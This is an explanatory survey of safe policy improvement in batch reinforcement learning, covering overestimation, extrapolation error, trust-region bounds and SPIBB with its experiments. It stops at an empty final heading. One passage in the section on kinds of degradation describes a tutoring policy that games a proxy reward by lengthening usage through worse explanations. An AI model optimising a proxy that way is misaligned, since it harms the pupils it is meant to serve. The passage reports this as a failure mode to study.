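# Keeping a learned policy close to its baseline in batch reinforcement learning: methods, guarantees and failures

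## Learning from a fixed batch, and how a policy gets worse

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. At each step the program observes a state (such as the readings on a patient's chart or the joint angles of a robot), takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In online reinforcement learning, the usual form, the program acts in its environment while it learns, so it soon finds out from the rewards if an action was bad.

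In batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, a program must learn a policy from a fixed set of records, without acting to collect more. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as one example, where the actions are the treatments that physicians chose and nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients so that it could improve. The behaviour policy is the one that collected the data. The baseline policy is the one now in use, and a replacement should perform at least as well. The two are often the same. Copying the baseline would be safe but would improve nothing, so the new policy should depart from it only where the records justify doing so, which is difficult. Researchers mainly guard against unjustified departures by keeping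 the new policy close to something known or by lowering the estimated value of actions with few records.

### Returns, critics and rounds of data

The goal is to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37. Most methods learn a critic, or Q-function, Q(s, a), that estimates the return that follows action a in state s. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the policy's average Q-value in that state. If a policy is equally likely to choose either of two actions with Q-values of 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.4 and the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. Shifting probability towards actions with positive advantage improves the policy if the critic is right.

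A batch can stay fixed or grow. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, describe the growing batch as a series of rounds. In each round, a fixed policy collects data, and the algorithm then trains a new policy on everything collected so far. The new policy collects the data for the next round. According to *MBCAL* (2019), many recommender systems nearly follow this pattern because their operators cannot update the policy after every click. The rounds can be few and large, as in *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

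An online learner can repair a bad policy promptly, but in a growing batch the bad policy serves a whole round of users. Laroche and Tachet des Combes add that those users may then leave. In their model, each user brings a random number of users into the next round, and if that number averages below one in the long run, the supply of data almost surely dies out. At an average of 0.9, a thousand users shrink to about 350 in ten rounds. They also warn that a policy that never strays from familiar behavior collects nothing new, which hurts later rounds. A fixed batch has no later rounds, so caution does less harm there, but errors go uncorrected until someone uses the policy.

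### Why a maximum picks out errors

Suppose that in some state the behaviour policy took one action 900 times, with a mean reward of 0.50, and took ten other actions once each. Each of the ten has a true mean reward of 0.40, and each recorded reward includes normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The learner averages the recorded rewards for each action and picks the action with the highest average.

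Each estimate on its own is as likely to be too low as too high. But the largest of ten normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above their common mean, so the highest of the ten estimates averages 0.40 + 1.54 × 0.3, or about 0.86, when the true value is 0.40. If the data collection were repeated many times, at least one of the ten estimates would exceed the baseline's 0.50 about 99% of the time. The learner therefore almost always gives up a fifth of the baseline's reward, while estimating a gain of about 70% on average.

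This gets worse with more rare actions. With a hundred instead of ten, the best appears to be worth about 1.15. More trials help only if they are of the rare actions. Once each of the ten has about 22 trials, the expected value of their highest average falls below 0.50, but another 9,000 trials of the familiar action would not lower it.

Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning*, explain overestimation in general terms. Even if the estimation errors average zero, Jensen's inequality implies that the expected maximum of the estimates is at least as large as the true maximum, and the gap grows with the variance of the errors. The variance is largest for actions with the fewest records, so maximisation pulls the policy towards those actions.

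In the example, every action had at least one trial. A neural-network critic also returns values for actions that nobody ever took, and a robot with continuous motor commands has infinitely many of these. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error and trace them to three causes. First, the batch may lack records near the action. Second, when outcomes are random, a finite sample gives skewed estimates of how likely each next state is. Third, training weights each record equally, so the critic fits states and actions common under the behaviour policy more closely than those the new policy favours. Extrapolation error can make the critic underestimate an action, so that the policy passes it over and at worst misses an improvement, or overestimate it, so that the policy takes it.

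### How the error spreads

The damage described so far is confined to one state. It spreads to others because critics usually learn by bootstrapping, which means building one estimate on another, rather than from complete returns. The training target for Q(s, a) is r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is the action that the policy under training would take there. Levine and colleagues point out that the states in this formula all come from the data, and only a′ can fall outside it.

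Suppose an earlier state leads to the one with the eleven actions, through an action that appears 900 times in the data and always earns zero reward. With γ = 0.99, the best return attainable from the earlier state is 0.99 × 0.50, or about 0.50, but the target is 0.99 × 0.86, or about 0.85. The 900 records are accurate, and this large error comes entirely from an action tried once in the next state. Ten steps before the eleven-action state, the estimate is still about 0.78, which is higher than the value of a well-documented alternative worth 0.70.

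Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put the accumulation into one line. Write ζₖ(s, a) for the critic's total error after k rounds of updating and δₖ(s, a) for the new error that round k introduces. Then

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)].

If every round adds at most δ everywhere, the right-hand side settles at δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. This is an upper bound. Errors of opposite sign could partly cancel, but choosing the highest estimate at each step makes this less likely. Fakoor and colleagues describe a further loop in which inflated targets raise the critic's values for recorded actions, the network generalises the rise to unrecorded ones, and the next targets are higher still.

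In online training, the policy tries an overrated action, receives less reward than predicted, and the estimate falls. With a fixed batch, the policy can't try the action, so this correction doesn't happen. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still cites the spread of extrapolated values through the targets as the reason for restricting policies to actions that the data supports.

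A policy can also go wrong without a critic, by reaching states unlike those in the data. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that is given the correct action for every recorded state and learns to imitate it. If the learner errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more. If it can also collect correct labels in the states it reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the two expressions give 100 and 1. A bound of 100 is no guarantee, since an episode of 100 steps can contain at most 100 mistakes.

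### Four kinds of degradation

Degradation means a fall in true performance, and it takes four forms that call for different comparisons.

A new policy can perform worse than the baseline as soon as it is deployed. In the eleven-action example, it scores 0.40 instead of the baseline's 0.50. Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in deep networks, even when the learner trained on exactly the same records as the agent that collected them. Detecting the problem requires a reliable estimate of how well each policy performs. The baseline's estimate is usually available because the baseline has been running, but the new policy's estimate comes from the critic, whose errors are the source of the problem.

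Performance can decline with further training. Kumar and colleagues used a standard method to train a policy and a critic together on a fixed set of expert records from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy's returns were negative, while the critic's values were large and positive. Levine and colleagues describe a pattern they call "unlearning", in which the return rises and then drops sharply as updates continue. The critic's values alone don't show when to stop training. Larger datasets did not generally prevent unlearning, even though it looks like overfitting. Laroche and Tachet des Combes note that some other algorithms produce worse policies from larger datasets, even on average.

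A policy's performance can drop when it moves from batch to live training. Batch training is now often a first stage. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that in robotics and language models, further learning from experience routinely follows it. The drop is measured against the policy's own return at the end of the batch stage. A policy may come through that stage without getting worse, then decline during its first live updates and recover afterwards. Whether the temporary drop matters depends on who is using the system at the time.

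Finally, true quality can fall while the proxy reward rises. A proxy reward is the measured or learned quantity that training maximises in place of what people want. For example, a tutoring program might be rewarded for the number of minutes pupils spend using it. A policy can increase those minutes by giving worse explanations, and even a critic that predicts minutes perfectly would rate that policy higher. Detecting the fall in quality requires a separate measurement, such as an exam, because more data on minutes would not reveal it.

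### How far one policy is from another

Keeping a policy close to a reference policy requires a measure of the distance between them. Suppose that, in some state, a behaviour policy takes actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.10 and 0, and a new policy takes them with probabilities 0.50, 0.50 and 0.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any event. Here it is 0.40, the difference for action A. KL divergence is the average log ratio of the first policy's probability to the second's, over actions drawn from the first. It is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, with the new policy first, and about 0.37 with the behaviour policy first.

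If one percentage point of the new policy's probability now moves from B to C, an action that the behaviour policy never takes, the total variation distance stays at 0.40. The KL divergence from the new policy to the behaviour policy becomes infinite, while the reverse divergence remains 0.37 to two decimals. Fakoor and colleagues chose the reverse form because it can be estimated from the recorded actions without a model of the behaviour policy. Its drawback is that it barely changes when a little probability moves onto an untried action.

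The support of the behaviour policy is the set of actions that it takes with non-negligible probability in a state, here A and B. A policy that always takes B stays inside the support, although its total variation distance from the behaviour policy is 0.90 and its KL divergence is 2.30. If B is the best action, a KL limit of 0.5 would rule out the best policy. Cases like this led Kumar and colleagues to argue for restricting the learned policy to this support and leaving the probabilities within it free. Levine and colleagues give the example of a behaviour policy that chooses uniformly at random. Its data covers every action, yet a tight KL limit would force the learned policy to stay nearly random too.

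The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on what counts as "non-negligible". In practice, someone has to choose a threshold ε. Ni and colleagues, for example, count an action as supported if its share of the records in a state exceeds ε. In the state with 910 records, each of the ten rare actions has a share of 0.11%, so a threshold of 1% excludes them all, while 0.1% admits them all, including the one with the false 0.86. The same share can also mean very different numbers of trials, since 1% of 100,000 records is 1,000 trials and 1% of 200 is two.

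### Where a safeguard can act

*SMAC* (2026) sorts most batch methods by how they avoid inflated targets: some train the policy to stay near the recorded actions, some restrict which actions may enter the target, and some lower the critic's values for unfamiliar actions. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* distinguishes safeguards on the policy from safeguards on the critic. Limiting the size of each update is a third option that predates deep batch learning. Kumar and colleagues credit Kakade and Langford with showing that large policy updates can be destructive even when the learner keeps collecting data.

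Limiting the policy directly restricts what the system will do and makes the result depend on the quality of the data. Kumar and colleagues prove a two-term error bound in which widening the set of allowed policies raises the term for poor coverage and lowers the term for good policies left out, so no setting is safest for every dataset. Lowering the value estimates (pessimism) still lets the policy choose any action whose lowered estimate is high enough, so the result depends on lowering the right estimates. Too much of either safeguard does harm that may appear only later. Ni and colleagues warn that actions which batch training has pushed to near-zero probability are hard to recover in live training, even if they turn out to be good.

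A limit on each update restricts only how far the policy moves from its previous version, so small changes can accumulate. After a hundred updates, each with a total variation distance of 0.01, the policy can be at a distance of 1 from the one it started from, which means the two share no actions.

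## Why small policy changes limit the loss

Most proximity constraints rest on an argument from *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002). The argument starts from an exact formula for the difference in return between two policies. The formula depends on the states the new policy visits, which nobody can observe without running it. The argument therefore uses the old policy's states instead and bounds the resulting error.

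### The performance difference lemma

Write π for the old policy, π′ for the new one and J for the expected return. V(s) is the old policy's expected return from state s, so its advantages are A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The lemma is

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …],

where the average is over episodes that the new policy generates.

The proof takes a few lines. Averaged over the possible next states s′, an advantage equals r + γV(s′) − V(s). Along an episode, the discounted sum of these terms is

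[r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)] + …

The term γV(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later value, so these terms cancel and leave r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … − V(s₀). Under the new policy, the discounted rewards sum, on average, to J(π′). V(s₀) averages to J(π) because both policies start from the same states.

This means the return cannot fall if the new policy's average advantage is zero or more in every state. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) points out that estimation error will usually leave some states where the average advantage is negative. How much those states lower the return depends on how often the new policy visits them, but the learner has only seen how often the old policy does. Practical methods therefore compute an estimated gain, which is the same sum with the new policy's actions but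 with states weighted by how often the old policy visits them.

The estimated gain can differ greatly from the true change in return. Suppose a delivery robot starts at a junction and returns are not discounted. Taking the road earns 1.0. The footpath leads to a second decision, where the old policy drives slowly and earns 1.2. The old policy takes the footpath 1% of the time, so its return is 1.002. The new policy always takes the footpath, drives fast there and earns nothing. Taking the footpath has an advantage of 0.198, and driving fast on it has an advantage of −1.2. In the estimated gain, the advantage of driving fast has a weight of 1%, because the old policy takes the footpath 1% of the time, and the total is 0.198 − 0.012 = 0.186. In the lemma, it has a weight of 100%, because the new policy always takes the footpath, and the true change is 0.198 − 1.2 = −1.002.

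### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's remedy is to mix a little of the new policy into the old:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′.

At each step the robot follows π′ with probability α and π otherwise. Its true gain over π is then 0.186α − 1.188α², which is about 0.006 at α = 0.05 and peaks at about 0.007 near α = 0.08. Beyond α = 0.157 the robot does worse than it did under π. The benefit grows in proportion to α, but the harm grows mostly with α² because it usually requires two departures from π in one episode, one to go onto the footpath and another to drive fast.

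For the general case, let Ā be the average advantage of π′ over the states that the old policy visits, and let ε be the largest size of its average advantage in any single state. Kakade and Langford prove that

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [Ā − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α))].

If Ā is positive, a small enough α always makes the right-hand side positive. The new policy may choose badly in some states as long as it chooses well on average. But switching fully to the policy that looks best can lower the return by as much as 2γe/(1 − γ) if the value estimates are wrong by up to e in some state. At γ = 0.99, that is 198e.

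The resulting algorithm, conservative policy iteration, repeatedly finds a policy whose average advantage Ā appears high and estimates that advantage from newly collected trajectories. If the estimate is too small, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it mixes the new policy into the current one with weight α. Kakade and Langford scale returns by 1 − γ, so that they lie between 0 and the largest reward R. With this scaling, α = (1 − γ)Ā/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least Ā²/(8R). For R = 1, Ā = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the algorithm follows the new policy at one step in 4,000 on average and gains at least 0.00125. If the search for a better policy is accurate to within 0.1, the algorithm stops after at most 7,200 rounds.

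The guarantee also applies to the return from a starting distribution that the designer chooses, preferably one that covers many states. Kakade and Langford concede that an update cannot in general improve both this return and the return from the real starting states.

The mixing weight in conservative policy iteration depends on worst-case constants. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) extends the scheme to problems too large for a table of states. It makes the weight proportional to the estimated average advantage, divided by the distance between the policies and by the spread of the advantages. Where possible, it also corrects the weight for inconsistency in the critic's estimates.

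### The trust-region bound

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, since each update adds another policy to the mixture. Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any two policies. Let α now be the largest total variation distance between them in any state, and ε the largest size of any single advantage. Then

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ estimated gain − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)².

One proof that small policy changes limit the loss compares the two policies by running them with shared random numbers. If their action distributions are within total variation distance α of each other in every state, the random numbers can be shared so that both policies choose the same action in any given state with probability at least 1 − α.

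In any state, the old policy's average advantage is zero by definition, so the new policy's average advantage depends only on the draws where the two policies choose different actions. These are at most a fraction α of all draws, and swapping one action for another changes the advantage by at most 2ε. The new policy's average advantage is therefore between −2αε and 2αε in every state.

Until the policies first disagree, they visit the same states. The chance of a disagreement before step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. The estimated gain can be wrong at step t only in those episodes, and by no more than 4αε, the width of the range. Adding up the discounted errors over all steps gives a penalty of

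4εγα² / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))].

Replacing the last factor by the smaller 1 − γ gives the simpler form above. One α in the penalty comes from how much the actions change, and the other from the chance that the policy is already in a different state.

The chance that a policy has deviated from its baseline grows quickly with the number of steps. If it deviates with probability 5% at each step, only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of 100-step episodes contain no deviation. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) measures the same effect by the share of discounted time spent in each state. The total variation distance between two policies' shares is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance between their action probabilities. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 99, so an average distance of 0.005 between action probabilities could shift about half of the discounted time to different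 states.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, so that no single action changes the expected return by more than 1 from the old policy's average. The penalty is then 39,600α². The estimated gain is at most 2αε/(1 − γ), or 200α, and reaching that maximum requires the new policy to achieve the largest possible advantage in every state it visits.

| α | 100-step episodes untouched | Largest estimated gain | Penalty | Penalty before simplifying |
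|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.005 | 61% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 2.00 | 3.96 | 1.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 10.00 | 99.00 | 16.64 |

At α = 0.01, the penalty of 3.96 exceeds the largest possible estimated gain, so the bound does not guarantee improvement. It guarantees improvement only if α is below about 0.005. The bound is this strict partly because of the final simplification. Without that step, the penalty at α = 0.01 is 1.99, just under the largest possible estimated gain, and the threshold rises to about 0.0101. Both thresholds assume that the update achieves this largest gain. If the estimated gain is a tenth of the maximum, the simplified bound requires α below 0.0005.

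Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theory allows only very small steps. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, maximises the estimated gain while limiting the KL divergence from the old policy. It limits the average divergence over the visited states rather than the divergence in the worst state, and it ignores error in the estimated advantages. With a limit of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, TRPO trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. An earlier method that used a fixed penalty instead of a limit failed to produce hopping or walking that moved forward. TRPO also checks each step before accepting it, and without this check some large steps caused catastrophic drops in performance.

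Achiam and colleagues later derived a guarantee for updates of TRPO's kind. An update can lower the return by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where δ is the KL limit. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this is about 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any possible loss at the settings that worked in practice. The theory explains why harm grows faster than benefit as steps get larger, but the evidence that steps of this size are safe comes from experiments.

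Long sequences make the gap wider. Language-model training usually has no discounting (γ = 1), which makes the original penalty divide by zero. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points this out and derives a version for responses of finite length. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a response of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time) with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. They calculate that the classical bound on the error is 1,677, although the largest possible reward in their setting is 1. Their own bounds grow more slowly with length, but the tightest still allows an error of 4.1 in the same example. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies stricter limits to early tokens, since a change there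 affects everything that follows, and also limits the total drift so far.

### What a fixed batch cannot supply

The bound assumes that the current policy's advantages are known exactly and that states are sampled by running that policy. An online learner can approximate both conditions by collecting new data after every update. In Schulman and colleagues' simulated robot experiments, TRPO collected new data 200 times, with 50,000 to a million steps each time.

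A fixed batch comes closest to these conditions at the first update, if the behaviour policy is also the baseline. The batch then contains the states that the current policy visits and the returns that followed its actions. Advantage estimates for rare actions are still unreliable, like the estimate of 0.86 for an action worth 0.40. After the first update, the batch lacks the new policy's states and returns because a different policy collected the data, so a critic has to extrapolate the missing values.

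In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* (2021), an online learner trains on samples from its last few policies, so the penalty depends on the distance from the new policy to the ones that collected the samples. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the size of the new step plus the sizes of the steps in between. *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse* (2022) describes the larger distance as the drawback of reuse. An online learner can limit the distance by discarding old samples. With a fixed batch, the policy that collected the samples never changes, so the distance grows as the learned policy moves away from it.

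The side-by-side proof shows how far the policy can move from the behaviour policy before the guarantee disappears. Let β be the size of the latest update and D the total distance from the updated policy to the behaviour policy, both measured in the worst state. The penalty becomes 4εγβD/(1 − γ)², with the factor β coming from the change in actions and D from the difference in states. The estimated gain is at most 2βε/(1 − γ). Both are proportional to β, so making the update smaller no longer helps. At γ = 0.99, the penalty exceeds the largest possible estimated gain once D passes about 0.005, so the guarantee disappears. Five updates of 0.001 in the same direction nearly reach that limit, even with exact advantages for every new policy.

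*Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) argues more optimistically that an online method which limits the ratio between new and old action probabilities can also learn from a batch, because a fixed dataset complicates the analysis but still allows steady improvement by the same approach. The argument carries over in the sense that the lemma holds for any two policies, wherever the data came from. But the guarantee still needs accurate advantages for each successive policy, which the batch does not contain. Experiments are needed to determine whether repeated small steps work without them.

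### A cap on loss and on gain

The limit on the loss does not depend on the data or on how accurate the critic is. The new policy's average advantage is never below −2αε in any state, so by the lemma the return cannot fall by more than 2αε/(1 − γ). With α = 0.01, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible loss is 2. In the eleven-action example, moving five percentage points of probability from the familiar action to the overrated one lowers expected reward by 0.005, while a full switch lowers it by 0.10. The critic would have predicted a gain of 0.018 for the five-point move.

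The protection this gives depends on ε. If one wrong action can end an episode that would otherwise have returned 100, ε may be close to 100, and the cap of 200 is more than the 100 that could be lost. This risk may not be visible in the batch, because a sensible behaviour policy rarely takes that action.

The cap also requires the policies to be close in every state. Most practical methods limit the average difference over recorded states, and Li and colleagues prove that a small average does not guarantee a small maximum. In their counterexample, two policies have a KL divergence of 1 in a single context and agree everywhere else. As that context becomes rarer, the average divergence approaches zero while the maximum stays at 1. A new policy that reaches that context often could lose far more than the average suggests.

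The bound on total loss also depends on which policy the distance is measured from. Keeping every new policy within 0.01 of the baseline limits the total loss to 2 after any number of updates, but if the distance is measured from the previous policy instead, the bound rises to 200 after a hundred updates.

The cap also applies to gains, so a policy that can lose at most 2 can gain at most 2. Closeness to the baseline alone is no reason to expect a gain, because small harmful changes satisfy the limit on policy change as well as small helpful ones do. Any guarantee of improvement requires evidence about the actions themselves, such as how often each one appears in the data.

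## Copying the baseline where data is scarce: SPIBB

Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) lets a new policy differ from the baseline only where the batch has enough data. It counts how often each state-action pair (one action in one state) appears in the batch. If a pair appears fewer than N times, the new policy must take that action in that state with exactly the baseline's probability. The method optimises the remaining probabilities without limiting how far they move. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not building one value estimate on another.

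The basic version suits problems with few enough states to list. It builds a model of the environment from the batch, using the average reward recorded for each state-action pair and how often each next state followed that pair. It then alternates between computing the current policy's Q-values in this model and improving the policy within the limits, until the policy stops changing. It needs the baseline's action probabilities as well as the batch.

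### One state with four actions

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the improvement step with a single state. They also define a relaxed version of SPIBB that can lower the probability of rarely recorded actions but not raise it.

| Action | Estimated value | Records | Baseline | Strict SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | too few | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 2 | enough | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
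| C | 3 | enough | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| D | 4 | too few | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The strict version first copies the baseline's probabilities for A and D, then gives the remaining 0.70 to C, the better of the two well-recorded actions. The relaxed version goes through the actions from the highest estimate to the lowest. D comes first and gets 0.20, because its probability is capped at the baseline's. C is next and has no cap, so it gets the remaining 0.80, which leaves nothing for B or A.

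An unconstrained learner would always choose D. Suppose D's estimate of 4 comes from a few lucky records and its true value is 1, while the other estimates are right. The unconstrained learner then earns 1.0, the baseline 2.0, strict SPIBB 2.4 and relaxed SPIBB 2.6. If D really is worth 4, both versions of SPIBB miss most of the available improvement, because neither can raise the probability of an action with too few records above the baseline's.

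The rule also stops errors from spreading to earlier states. In the earlier example with one action tried 900 times and ten actions tried once each, a threshold of N = 10 makes the strict policy identical to the baseline. The critic still includes the ten rare actions in the value it passes back, but gives each a weight of only about 0.1%. That value therefore averages about 0.50, compared with 0.86 for the unconstrained maximum.

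### What the theorem promises

For the strict version, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_new) − J(π_b) ≥ modelled gain − 4V/(1 − γ) × √[(2/N) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)].

Here π_b is the baseline, V is the largest possible absolute return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The modelled gain is the new policy's improvement in the model built from the batch.

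The proof rewrites the problem so that the learner chooses only among well-recorded actions. Between these choices, the policy may take several actions copied from the baseline. Because the baseline collected the data, the batch shows where those sequences lead. Each estimate the learner uses is therefore based on at least N records, and the square-root term bounds its error. Such errors can change the estimate of a policy's return by at most 2V/(1 − γ) times that term. The learner may overestimate the new policy's return and underestimate the baseline's at the same time, so the factor of 2 becomes 4.

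This theorem generalises an earlier one, whose bound used the smallest count of any state-action pair in the batch. Some pairs usually have no records, so the earlier bound gave no useful guarantee in any of the experiments. SPIBB's bound instead uses N, which the user chooses.

The guarantee is still very loose. For a task with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1, setting N = 20 and δ = 0.05 gives a margin of about 128, which is about 128 times the largest possible return. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would require an N of about 33 million. The term 2^|S| contributes most of the logarithm, so for larger problems the required N grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. The relaxed version has no guarantee.

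### A hundred thousand repeats on a small grid

The main test used a task of that size. A program moves through a 5×5 grid from the bottom left corner to the top right, where it receives a reward of 1. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time and to either side 10% of the time each. The baseline's return is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 batches at each batch size, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, trained a policy on each with every method and computed its true return. They report the mean return and the 1%-CVaR, the mean over the worst 1% of runs.

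Planning in the estimated model without any safeguard beat the baseline on average, but larger batches did not always give better results. The worst 1% of these runs fell far below the baseline, sometimes even with very large batches. The actions the baseline takes least often may appear only once or twice even in a large batch, so the planner still overrates some of them.

Relaxed SPIBB stayed above the baseline in the worst 1% of runs. The strict version did nearly as well but fell below the baseline when N was low and the batch had only 10 trajectories. Raising N to 20 made both versions more conservative, but they still came close to the optimum on large batches.

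Reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), a pessimistic alternative, subtracts κ/√n from the reward of each state-action pair with n records and then plans as usual. With κ = 0.003 it matched relaxed SPIBB on average, but its worst runs on small batches performed very badly. It was also hard to tune. At 0.002 the penalty had almost no effect, while at 0.004 the policy avoided the goal because the states near it had few records. Laroche and colleagues calculated that the theory behind the method implies a κ of about 100 for this task, more than 30,000 times the value that worked.

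Robust planning, another method compared, maximises the return in the worst model consistent with the data. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data was plentiful, and never headed for the goal. High-confidence policy improvement, which tests candidate policies by importance sampling before accepting one, was nearly safe but produced smaller improvements.

The proof assumes that the baseline collected the data. Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB on batches collected by a random policy, while still copying from the original baseline. SPIBB still beat its rivals, but neither version was fully safe when N was 10 or less and the batch had at most 20 trajectories. The strict version was now slightly better than the relaxed one. Removing probability from rare actions usually helps when a sensible baseline collects the data, because it rarely takes actions that it has reason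 to avoid. When a random policy collects the data, an action's rarity is no sign that it should be avoided.

Laroche and colleagues suggest that relaxed SPIBB's advantage may not hold in the growing-batch setting either, because it drops rare actions that may be needed in later rounds.

### Weak and strong baselines

A single grid could favour one method by luck, so the second test generated a new environment for every run. Each had 50 states (the paper's appendix gives 25) and four actions, and each action could lead to four next states. The baseline's quality ranged from 10% to 90% of the way between a random policy and the best one.

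With the weakest baselines, unprotected planning and RaMDP outperformed SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. These baselines were close to random, so almost any policy fitted to the data beat them, but SPIBB kept copying them until the batch was large.

With the baseline 90% of the way from random to optimal, the order reversed, and Laroche and colleagues judge only SPIBB to be safe. Safety here is approximate. They score results on a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 the optimum, and they defend a score of −0.5 as both a good performance and a loss that their theorem allows. They are right that the performance is good, since the scale magnifies small differences when the baseline is strong. A score of −0.5 here still puts the policy 85% of the way from random to optimal. Their appeal to the theorem is much weaker. With 50 states, N = 10 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's margin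 is about 236 on a task where no return exceeds 1, so no result could have contradicted it.

In this hardest setting, relaxed SPIBB was slightly unsafe when N was too low. With a higher N, the losses disappeared and some improvement remained.

### The helicopter task

In larger problems, the same state hardly ever occurs twice, so exact counts are useless. Laroche and colleagues built a neural-network version, SPIBB-DQN, and tested it on a simulated helicopter whose state consists of its position and velocity. The program chooses among nine combinations of thrust. An episode ends when the helicopter leaves the area, with a reward between −1 and 10 depending on where it leaves, or when it flies too fast, with a reward of −1.

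A pseudo-count replaces the count by adding up contributions from records of the same action. Each record's contribution shrinks with its distance from the state and reaches zero at a distance of 1. Eight records at the state itself can therefore meet a threshold of N = 8, as can a much larger number of records from nearby. The theorem does not cover these pseudo-counts.

The experiment used 20 batches of each size and 15 training runs per batch, giving 300 runs at each setting. It compared SPIBB-DQN with the deep Q-network (DQN), which trains a neural-network critic and takes the action with the highest estimate. On batches of 10,000 transitions, plain DQN averaged −0.5, well below the baseline, and the worst 10% of its runs scored −1, the lowest possible result. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average when N was at least 1, but its worst 10% of runs did so only when N was at least 8. RaMDP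 stayed far below the baseline at every penalty tested.

Much of plain DQN's problem was inconsistent results. In a preliminary test on a single batch, it averaged 1.7, but its results varied widely from one random seed to another. The 300 runs therefore vary because of both the batch and the training. Since they cover only 20 batches per size, the figures for the worst runs reflect unlucky training more than unlucky data.

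### From a threshold to a budget

A threshold treats an action with N − 1 records as unknown and one with N records as fully known. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, requires in every state that

Σ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ B,

where the sum runs over the actions. The weight e(s, a) is a bound on the estimation error for that pair, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of records n grows. Changing the probability of a well-recorded action is cheap, and changing that of a rare one is expensive.

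If e is 1/√n, the four actions from before, with 4, 400, 100 and 4 records, have weights of 0.5, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. With a budget of 0.055, the best option is to move 0.37 of probability from action B to action C and leave A and D unchanged. With a budget of 0.2, the best allowed policy takes C with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4. This doubles the probability of D, the action with the highest estimate, although that estimate is based on only four records.

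In experiments on random environments with a strong baseline, the extra freedom helped Soft-SPIBB do better than SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Its worst 0.1% of runs fell slightly below the baseline only when the baseline was at 90% and the batch held fewer than 20 trajectories. On the helicopter task, the worst 10% of its runs at its best setting beat the baseline's average.

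### The proof that failed

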